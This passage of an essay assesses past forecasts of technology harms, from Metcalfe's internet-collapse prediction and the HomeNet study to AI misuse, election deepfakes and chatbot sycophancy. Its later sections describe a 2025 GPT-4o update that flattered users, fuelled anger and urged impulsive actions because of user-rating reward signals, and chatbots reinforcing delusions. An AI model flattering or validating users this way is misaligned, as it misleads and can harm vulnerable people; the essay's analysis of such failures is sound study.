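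Metcalfe had promised to eat the column if he was wrong. The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) describes how he kept the promise at a web conference in April 1997. He first offered to eat a cake decorated to look like the column, but the audience booed. He then tore up the page, put it in a blender with water and ate the pulp with a spoon.

Metcalfe publicly ate the column in which he had predicted the internet's collapse, but he retracted the prediction only in part. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) judged it by whether the internet had suffered a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours of service. In the worst outage of 1996, at AOL in August, they lost 118 million. He admitted he had been wrong, but also wrote "we were lucky" and "I stand by my story".

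A gigalapse, or a billion lost user-hours, is much easier to reach now than it was in 1996. If 40 million people were online then, all of them would have had to lose service for 25 hours. When Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours in October 2021, about 2.8 billion people were using at least one of them every day. By the method Metcalfe seems to have applied to AOL, that outage amounted to nearly 17 gigalapses, but few people would call it the collapse of the internet. If a forecast uses a fixed threshold, it can go from failed to successful simply because the number of users has grown.

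There is little sign that Metcalfe prevented the collapse by predicting it. He had called for internet providers to cooperate more closely in running the network, and by his own account they still weren't doing so in 1997. They had added capacity, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. His prediction was a false alarm, though an unusually useful one, because he gave a date and then reported the result himself. Rutkowski had warned a year and a half before Metcalfe that spam would destroy the network, but he gave no date, so nobody could hold him to it.

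### The Internet Paradox study

Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made a much more careful attempt to measure a harm. Starting in 1995, their HomeNet project gave Pittsburgh families computers and free internet access. The team asked people about their social lives and moods before they went online and again one to two years later, and recorded how much they used the internet in between. *Internet Paradox*, published in 1998, reported the results for 169 people in 73 families.

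Kraut and colleagues found that people who used the internet more talked less with their families, lost more of their social circle, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed. *The New York Times* reported at the time that each additional hour online per week went with a rise of 1 percent on the depression scale and 0.4 percent on the loneliness scale, and with the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate, which usually does them good. They suspected that time online was replacing time with family and close friends, and that people were forming weaker friendships instead.

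Hoffman, who also edited an academic journal, told Caruso that she would have rejected the paper. The study had no control group, and the team had recruited families through high schools and community organizations rather than at random. Kraut replied that the project had begun with a control group, but its members had little reason to keep filling in questionnaires. He had wanted participants who already knew one another so he could see how their relationships changed.

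The missing control group matters because people who sit on the boards of community organizations have unusually full social lives, and some of them would have cut back over two years with or without a computer. That can't fully explain the results, because heavier users changed more than lighter users. The team also found that people who were lonely or depressed at the start did not later use the internet more. But another event in a person's life, such as a new job or a breakup, could have both kept them at home with the computer and made them unhappy.

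In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and colleagues followed 208 of the project's participants for three years and found that most of the negative effects had faded. They also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, among whom internet use was generally associated with better communication and well-being. They had planned a proper control group this time, but most of its households got internet access on their own before the year ended.

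"Internet Paradox Revisited" offered two explanations for why the harms reported in 1998 had faded. Participants may have learned to use the internet better once the novelty wore off. The internet had also changed. In 1995 few of a person's relatives and friends were online, so time at the computer was mostly time away from them, but by 1999 many more could be reached by e-mail or instant message. If the second explanation is right, the 1998 result may have been correct at the time and later gone out of date.

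In the newer sample, outgoing people and those with plenty of support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and those with little support did worse. Although the general warning was a false alarm, a narrower warning about isolated people would have been accurate, at least in this study. These findings don't settle the current dispute about teenagers and social media, which concerns different products and mostly younger users.

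### The Year 2000 bug as a contrast

A prevented harm can easily look like a false alarm, and the Year 2000 bug is the usual example. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that billing, payroll and control systems could fail all at once on January 1, 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs in the United States and $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

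The Y2K bug was real. Programmers could point to the faulty lines of code, and the ones they missed did damage. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending on Y2K repairs was wasted, because places that did far less fared about as well. Italy, for example, started late and spent little, and many small businesses in the United States waited to see what would break. These cases are useful evidence because they show what happened to people who did little in advance, but the comparison is imperfect. Italian banks often ran the same software as American ones, and their suppliers had already repaired it for American customers. Countries that relied less on computers also had less to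 lose. And those who waited could fix small failures one at a time, which would have been much harder if every large bank had waited too.

The early repairs to large shared systems probably prevented serious trouble, while much of the later spending probably achieved very little. A warning can therefore be exaggerated even if acting on it prevented some real harm.

The same two questions, who acted because of the warning and what happened where nobody did, have clearer answers in the other cases. Nobody redesigned the internet between 1998 and 2002 to make people less lonely, and the effects faded anyway. The providers ignored Metcalfe's advice, and the network survived. The Communications Decency Act did not yet exist in 1995, so it can't explain why pornography remained a small share of traffic that year.

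### Orben's cycle of technology panics

The psychologist Amy Orben, who with Andrew Przybylski found only a tiny link between technology use and teenagers' well-being, has described why such scares keep coming back. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) she begins with radio. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Adults later said similar things about television, video games and smartphones. Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

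1. A new technology spreads among young people, and adults attribute other changes in their behavior to it.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which wins them attention, and ask scientists for the answer.
3. Scientists start again from the beginning, with no theory that carries over from the last technology, and argue about the same weak correlations.
4. Before they can agree, a newer technology arrives and everybody's attention moves to it.

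The Internet Paradox research fits the third and fourth stages quite well. Kraut's team collected its first data in 1995, published in 1998 and revised its findings in 2002, by which time the internet that families used had changed. Metcalfe's prediction doesn't fit at all, since it had nothing to do with children or behavior and was proved wrong within 13 months.

Orben's argument doesn't justify dismissing the latest warning, though people often use histories like this one to do so, reasoning that adults worried about radio and the children turned out fine. She argues that research comes too slowly to guide anyone, which leaves it unclear whether some of the old worries were justified. If scientists never worked out how radio dramas affected children, we can't conclude that the dramas were harmless.

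Lists of panics are also selective, because a warning that comes true stops being called a panic. They leave out doctors' warnings about cigarettes, Willis Ware's warning about break-ins, and the videotex team's warning about data leaving the home. A fair count would include every warning about a new technology, and nobody has made one. Even that count would only help people decide how skeptical to be of a warning before they look at the evidence for it.

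A warning can be worth acting on even if it is improbable. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above one in 20, so a sensible person could act on 20 such warnings and see 19 of them come to nothing. HomeNet's press release suggested that parents move the computer from a teenager's bedroom to a shared room. This was easy to do and decent advice, even though the finding behind it faded. The Communications Decency Act threatened publishers with prison, so it needed much better evidence than Rimm had.

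### What false alarms cost

Litigation over the Communications Decency Act of 1996 lasted more than a year, and Godwin spent two years trying to undo what he saw as the damage from Rimm's study. Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law, the Child Online Protection Act. Courts blocked it before it took effect, and the case ended only in January 2009, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's final appeal. Lawyers had spent more than a decade arguing over two laws that protected hardly any children. The section of the 1996 act that shields platforms from liability for what their users post did survive, and it has shaped the internet far more than the provisions Exon wanted.

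False alarms can also make people ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from tornadoes, where the same agency issues many warnings and every one can be checked. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people than otherwise expected. Warnings about technology are rarer and come from many different people, so the effect may be weaker.

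A false alarm can hurt the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it. Kraut's team had followed families for up to two years and published in a leading psychology journal. When critics attacked the study in 1998, Caruso's column compared it with Rimm's, which came from the same university, and reported fears that Kraut's study might have a similar effect on policy. Anyone who exaggerates a danger from AI today risks hurting the reputation of more careful researchers.

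## Forecasts of AI harm that can already be checked

Some forecasts of AI harm are now old enough to check in the same way as the warnings about the early internet. The most detailed ones date from 2018 to 2024, when software became able to write fluent text and imitate faces and voices.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) presented the group's findings and their own later research in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecast ran to early 2023.

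Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that the labor required limits many kinds of attack, and they expected AI to loosen that limit. Phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to get passwords or money, works better when the message fits the victim, but somebody has to research the victim and write the message. A fraudster who can write 20 tailored messages a day and fools one recipient in 20 gets one victim a day. With software that writes 20,000 equally good messages a day, the same fraudster would get 1,000.

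"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report that looked five years ahead, described chatbots that would win a victim's trust in long conversations and "perhaps eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals faked the finance director and several colleagues. The report also forecast automated hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Both cases came after the five-year period, the first by a year and the second by nearly three.

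The predictions of physical attacks have held up worst. In one scenario, assassins hide a bomb in a cleaning robot, which recognizes a finance minister and drives up to her. Nothing much like that has happened. Police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, but he drove the truck there himself.

Brundage and colleagues called their scenarios illustrations rather than definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to count every one that didn't happen as a failed prediction. They described fraud and hacking precisely and identified the cause correctly, but did not estimate how much harm to expect.

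The report deliberately excluded unintended harms such as biased software, which other researchers were already studying, and indirect ones such as unemployment. But its scenarios also omitted one kind of deliberate misuse that was already happening. Its scenario for fake video was about heads of state, while in late 2017 Reddit users had begun to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, which gave "deepfakes" their name. Two years later the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96 percent of them were pornographic.

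### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The report had suggested assessing risks before publishing AI research. OpenAI, where three of the report's 26 authors worked, tried this a year later with GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word). In February 2019 it released the smallest of four versions and held back the other three because it feared they would be used to generate fake news, impersonate people in e-mail and automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions one at a time, the last in November.

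*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in those nine months OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and few had explicit plans. OpenAI attributed most of this discussion to press coverage of its own warning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

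This monitoring could detect amateurs but not intelligence services, which don't plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

OpenAI's caution can't be the main reason so little happened, because students at Brown University built and published a similar model before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, and no wave of fake news followed. The warning about GPT-2 itself was therefore a false alarm. The delay did give researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text, and other laboratories copied the approach. But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that this approach is fragile, because the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the files needed to run it, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered a hosted version.

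Solaiman and colleagues made a better forecast about how misuse would become easier. Getting GPT-2 to produce convincing text reliably took skill, so they expected somebody to build an easy interface that unskilled people could misuse, though they couldn't tell when. OpenAI built one itself, selling access to GPT-3 from 2020 and launching ChatGPT in 2022. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a case close to what it had feared in 2019: Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

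Their report also lists GPT-2's beneficial uses. Chatbots appear there under "Entertainment".

### The 2021 list of language-model risks

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, covered much more ground. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They described 21 risks in six areas and labeled each one "observed" or "anticipated". Only four of the 21 were malicious uses, and all four were "anticipated". The main ones turned out as follows:

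| Risk named in 2021 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| False information, including bad legal and medical advice | Arrived; lawyers have repeatedly cited court cases that chatbots invented |
| Fraud and impersonation | Arrived |
| Help with cyberattacks | Arrived |
| Too much trust in human-like chatbots | Arrived |
| Energy use | Arrived; running the models now takes a great deal of electricity |
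| Toxic language | Smaller than feared in the main chatbots, with lapses such as Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 |
| Leaks of private training data | Researchers have extracted such data, but there are few known victims |
| Cheaper disinformation | Common, but with little measured effect on voters |
| Lost jobs and damage to creative work | Still in dispute |

Companies have probably prevented at least some of the toxic language that was forecast. Weidinger and colleagues cited a test in which GPT-3 compared Muslims to terrorists in 23 percent of cases. Companies could repeat tests like that one, and they trained their chatbots until the results improved.

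In the list's entry on false information, Weidinger and colleagues thought a model that is right 99 percent of the time might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. For example, a lawyer would check every citation from a model that got half of them wrong, but might not check the hundredth citation from a model after finding the first 99 correct.

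The list covers exam cheating in one sentence, at the end of a discussion of scams. In a 2025 survey of British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, 88 percent had used AI for assessed work and 18 percent had put AI-written text directly into it. Much of the use in the first figure is probably legitimate, but few teachers would now consider cheating with AI a minor subject. The list doesn't include fake sexual images because it left out models that combine language with images. It also left out dangers that depended on much more capable AI.

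Forecasts about flattery and delusion are harder to score. Weidinger and colleagues described a chatbot that agrees when a user brings up a harmful stereotype, which earlier research had called the "yea-sayer" effect. They also wrote that false output could make people more confident in a belief they already held without good evidence. They mentioned companion chatbots and "addictive applications", and gave the example of a chatbot that falsely tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist. They covered nearly every element of the harm in separate entries, but never described a chatbot that agrees with a disturbed person for weeks.

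The list reached people who could act on it, because a leading laboratory wrote it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which reviewed dozens of such lists, found that this one and its companion papers were among the most cited, and used the list as the starting point for its own classification.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population lived in countries that held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum named misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and said AI was making it worse. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording had circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. A New Orleans magician had made the recording, which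 he said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

Companies and governments acted on the warnings. In February, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to work on preventing, detecting and labeling election fakes, The New Republic reported. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

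Several groups then counted what had happened. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *Wired*'s worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that producing the same content without AI, using actors or photo editors, would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

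Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI, found just 16 confirmed viral cases of AI-made falsehoods during the British general election, according to IET (2024). Stockwell told Parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was no conclusive evidence that such falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. The US campaign had far more viral cases than the elections the institute had studied earlier, but the institute called the volume "still relatively moderate", according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

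*The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body in Zürich, is more pessimistic. It covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive elections. In its announcement, IPIE (2025) said that four fifths of those countries had at least one incident and that 69 percent of incidents played a harmful role. But the incidents come from media reports, and the 69 percent reflects how those reports portrayed them, not their effect on the vote. The total also averages about four incidents per country, which is few for a national election campaign.

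Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the AI-made fakes mattered so little partly because crude methods already worked. In the United States, fact-checkers found seven times as many "cheap fakes" (made by ordinary editing or mislabeling) as AI-made ones. In Bangladesh, they found more than 20 times as many. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

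Their other reason concerns demand. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not to distribute, which is close to Gowder's point about the internet in 1998. The people most willing to believe a political lie mostly agree with its message already, so more lies compete for the attention of the same partisans, and few undecided voters see them.

The companies' promises probably don't explain the result, because anyone who wanted to avoid their restrictions could have downloaded a free model or used the cheap methods that were more common. The fine may have discouraged people from imitating the Biden calls, so a small part of the predicted harm could have been prevented, though most of the prediction was a false alarm.

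A related forecast did better. In 2018 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a crowd at an airport, though thousands of people had been there. Atlantic Council (2024) notes that months of warnings about AI fakes had prepared the public to doubt a real photograph. In Britain, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention, and he received online abuse.

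### Fraud, sexual images and the 2026 midterms

Kapoor and Narayanan limited their argument to political misinformation, and it doesn't extend far beyond that. They set aside the four scams in the database because a more convincing video could well make a scam more effective. A fraudster needs to deceive only one person with access to a bank account, whereas a political liar needs a large audience. The fraudster's target also has no partisan wish to believe the lie. The employee in Hong Kong at first suspected the e-mail that invited him to the call, but seeing his colleagues' faces persuaded him.

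Sexual deepfakes can humiliate the person they show even if every viewer knows they are fake, so showing that few people believe them does not show that they are harmless. Stockwell reports that people made deepfake pornography of female British politicians during the 2024 campaign, distressing many of the women, and warns that such attacks may discourage other women from standing for election. Judging AI's effect on that election by the result alone would leave out these harms.

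IFES, an organization that helps countries run elections, argues in *Brave New Ballot* that the early data are no reason for less vigilance, partly because the volume of AI-made content is growing. The US midterms of November 2026 tested that argument. Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 such ads and noted that no federal rules covered them.

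The volume did grow, and the main users were campaigns that paid for airtime rather than foreign spies or anonymous pranksters. Still, the ads don't seem to have changed the outcome. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. The ads may have had some effect, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. But after two large rounds of voting, there is no good evidence that AI fakes have decided elections, as the most alarming forecasts said they would.

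### Early warnings about chatbots

While politicians and journalists watched for fakes, a different harm was developing in private conversations. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had described it decades earlier. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. If a user wrote that she was unhappy, it might ask whether coming to talk would help her not to be unhappy. The program understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients.

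In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with his simple program ELIZA "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By delusion he meant the belief that the program understood them, which is milder than the delusions psychiatrists now discuss. He identified part of the cause, which is that people attribute understanding to anything that answers fluently. He did not foresee another part, that companies would train chatbots on their users' approval. ELIZA never contradicted its users, but only because it had no opinions.

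More specific warnings came shortly before the harm. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that larger language models tended to repeat a user's own political views back to them, which they called sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading chatbots and traced it partly to training, because the people who rate answers sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. That year the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard wrote in a journal editorial that chatbots would probably produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. When the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, abruptly removed its erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their loss as grief.

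### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for most of its 500 million weekly users. Within days, users complained that it praised everything they wrote. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and then explained in unusual detail how the problem had arisen.

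OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen, even if nobody wants a model that flatters. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.80 and a flattering one at 0.70, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.60 and 0.75. If the user ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71. If they count for half, the flattering answer does, by 0.725 to 0.70. The two answers tie when the user ratings count for 40 percent, and the flattering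 answer scores higher at any weight above that.

Social networks went wrong partly by replacing readers' ratings with clicks. Going back to ratings would not have been enough, because a thumbs-up is also a rating, and people give it immediately, when flattery is most pleasant and before any bad advice has done damage.

OpenAI's checks before launch failed for much the same reason. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm this, and it launched the update anyway. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. They also covered some high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, but didn't check whether the model was too agreeable.

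This was closer to an ignored warning than to a failure to foresee the problem. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the launch process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a section against sycophancy.

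OpenAI also said that people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier. That may be true of ChatGPT, but Weizenbaum had watched people confide in a much cruder program in the 1960s, and Replika's users had been doing so for years. OpenAI had prepared mainly for propagandists and hackers, so it had little reason to look for harm to people who confided in its model. It also had a commercial reason not to look hard, since users liked the agreeable model. In its account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to stop a launch.

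### What the states allege, and what researchers have found

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also claim that it fosters emotional dependence and misleads parents (*OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, The News International, 2026). They argue that these harms arise because OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and points to the parental controls in its version for teenagers.

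No court has ruled on these claims. The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, so their cases depend heavily on what OpenAI told the public, and they could win without showing how many people ChatGPT has harmed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A settlement gives other states a reason to sue, even though it isn't a court finding.

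Research on chatbots and loneliness, like the Internet Paradox study, has trouble showing whether the technology makes people lonely or lonely people turn to it. A four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, published by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, did not settle the question. Participants who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it. The features that the researchers assigned at random, such as voice or text, made less difference.

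There is even less evidence on delusions. Psychiatrists have described patients whose chatbots went along with their false beliefs, but case reports can't show how often this happens or whether the patients would have fallen ill anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of them must have been ill before they used ChatGPT, since psychosis is not that rare. The estimate is little help in judging how many people chatbots have harmed, but it shows how many vulnerable people a single update to ChatGPT can reach.

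Judged by the five tests, the harm was identified early and its causes were known by 2023, but its size is still uncertain. The warnings reached the companies, and some were written by their own researchers, but most of the known action came after the harm.

### Deliberate misuse and ordinary use

Forecasters of the early internet described spammers and intruders well but mostly missed what ranked feeds would do to ordinary users. AI forecasts have only partly repeated this pattern. In 2018 and 2019, forecasters concentrated on misuse. Brundage and colleagues considered only misuse, and all three of OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 involved people who meant harm. These forecasters were right about fraud and hacking, but they and others overestimated political fakes and paid too little attention to sexual ones. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues devoted most of their paper to harms from ordinary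 use, and they were right about false information and bias.

Harms that show up in a single answer seem to have been easier to foresee than harms that build up over many. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated most of their risks with one question and one reply, a format that fits a wrong dose of medicine, a slur or a phishing e-mail. But a chatbot that agrees once with a worried user looks polite, and one that writes a single essay for a student looks helpful. The harm comes from repetition, so it won't show up in a list of sample answers or a short trial with a thumbs-up button.

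Tests on models had revealed sycophancy by 2022, but they could not show how it would affect a person over several months. The two clearest warnings about those effects came from Weizenbaum, who had watched his secretary use ELIZA, and Østergaard, who treated patients with psychosis.

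## Which foresight methods would have caught these harms

Weizenbaum and Østergaard based their forecasts on observation, while others used engineering details or economic models. The table compares the earliest good warnings of the main harms. A good warning is one that described the harm and gave a cause that turned out to matter.

| Harm | Earliest good warning | Method | Harm named | Cause right | Size and timing right | Reached people who could act | Action taken |
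|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Ware, 1967 | Checking each part of a system for weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Size uncertain | Yes | Partly |
| Junk mail | Postel, 1975 | Working through the network's rules | Partly | Yes | No estimate | Yes | Partly |
| Data leaving the home | Christian Science Monitor, 1981; videotex team, 1982 | Journalism; technology assessment | Yes | Yes | Timing roughly right | Yes | Partly |
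| Misinformation | Floridi, 1995 | Listing what deception needs and asking what would change | Yes | Partly | Timing roughly right | No | Late, for other reasons |
| Echo chambers | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996 | Network model | Yes | Partly | Weaker than feared | Yes | No |
| Platform concentration | Arthur, 1983 to 1996 | Economic model | Partly | Yes | No estimate | Executives, few regulators | Little |
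| Hostility and compulsive use from ranked feeds | None; Lanier came closest in 1995 | Reasoning about software that learns from its user | No | Partly | No estimate | Yes | Little |
| Fraud using AI | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Expert workshop and scenarios | Yes | Yes | Slightly early | Yes | Partly |
| Chatbots that feed delusions | Weizenbaum, 1976; Østergaard, 2023 | Watching users and patients | Yes | Partly | No estimate | Yes | Mostly afterwards |

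Most of these warnings came from one person or a small team who worked out how a system operated and who might abuse it or pay for it. None came from a survey or a forecasting tournament. But the table leaves out the wrong predictions these methods produced. For example, Bob Metcalfe also reasoned about who would pay for the internet, and he concluded that it would collapse in 1996.

Nobody in the table gave a usable estimate of how large the harm would be. The people who were good at finding harms mostly didn't try to measure them.

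### How often each method has been right

Judging a method fairly means checking all its forecasts, including the dull ones. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, dated 1964 to 2000, that looked at least ten years ahead, and could check 435 of them. It counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

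| Method | Correct forecasts | Share correct | Average error in years, for events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Extending trends described in words | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would have been right 21 percent of the time. The evidence doesn't support this conclusion for expert opinion, which scored below 21 percent. The statistical test could show only whether a method was worse than guessing, and a method that wasn't shown to be worse wasn't necessarily better.

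Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned the study, was not convinced by the 21 percent figure either. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains that old forecasts are hard to learn from because most forecasters never said how confident they were, and some forecasts are much easier than others. Many are also too vague. In 1964 a panel predicted "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This sounds like the internet, but the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

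The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the subject. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, and only 18 percent of all economic forecasts were correct, which may have made scenarios look worse than they are. All but one of the expert opinions came from a single study. None of the six subjects, which included population, energy and technology, was social harm. Extending a numerical trend works well for population because governments have counted people for centuries, but in 1995 nobody had a series of figures for misinformation.

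Forecasters have done better on computers than on most technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communication did. Paul Baran's 1971 list of home services was also nearly all correct about what people would do with a network, but it hardly mentioned what could go wrong.

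### Expert canvassing

In an expert canvassing, people with relevant knowledge agree or disagree with statements about the future in a single round, and can add comments. Elon University and Pew Research Center held 12 canvassings between 2004 and 2020, including four about life in 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed eight of the predictions in *Predicting the Internet* and interviewed some of the experts again.

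In 2009 and 2010, 81 percent of the experts agreed that the internet would have "enhanced human intelligence" by 2020, while 16 percent chose the opposite statement. The statement they agreed with also said that people would make better choices, and that the writer Nicholas Carr had been wrong to suggest Google was making people stupid. Experts who agreed with only part of it could not show that in their vote. It is also hard to judge whether the prediction came true. Vogels and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found signs of harm to people's attention, but also some support for the idea that the internet lets people go beyond what they have learned.

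In the same canvassing, 72 percent expected online cooperation to produce "significantly more efficient and responsive" governments, businesses and other institutions, while 26 percent chose the other option, that institutions would mostly keep their 20th-century habits. By one measure, governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, but most Americans doubted that their own officials were. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who had expected much deeper change, said he was surprised by how slowly it had come.

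The experts were warier about tolerance. In 2007 and 2008, 56 percent disagreed with the prediction that, largely thanks to the internet, tolerance would have "advanced significantly" by 2020. Their doubt was sensible but not quite a warning, because an expert could disagree while expecting no change at all. Vogels and colleagues count this doubt in the experts' favor and point to more than 1,000 hate groups active in the United States in early 2019. One of the experts they interviewed, the digital strategist Christine Boese, noted that acceptance of gay marriage had also spread very quickly.

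Lee Rainie of Pew was too generous when he called most of the predictions "striking in their accuracy" in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), a news release about the review. In 2005 and 2006, 56 percent of experts agreed that mobile communications would be available to anyone anywhere at extremely low cost. By 2020 about 93 percent of the world's people lived within reach of a 3G signal or better, but only 53.6 percent had used the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe. The experts split almost evenly on whether technology companies would protect users from government interference, with 51 percent saying yes.

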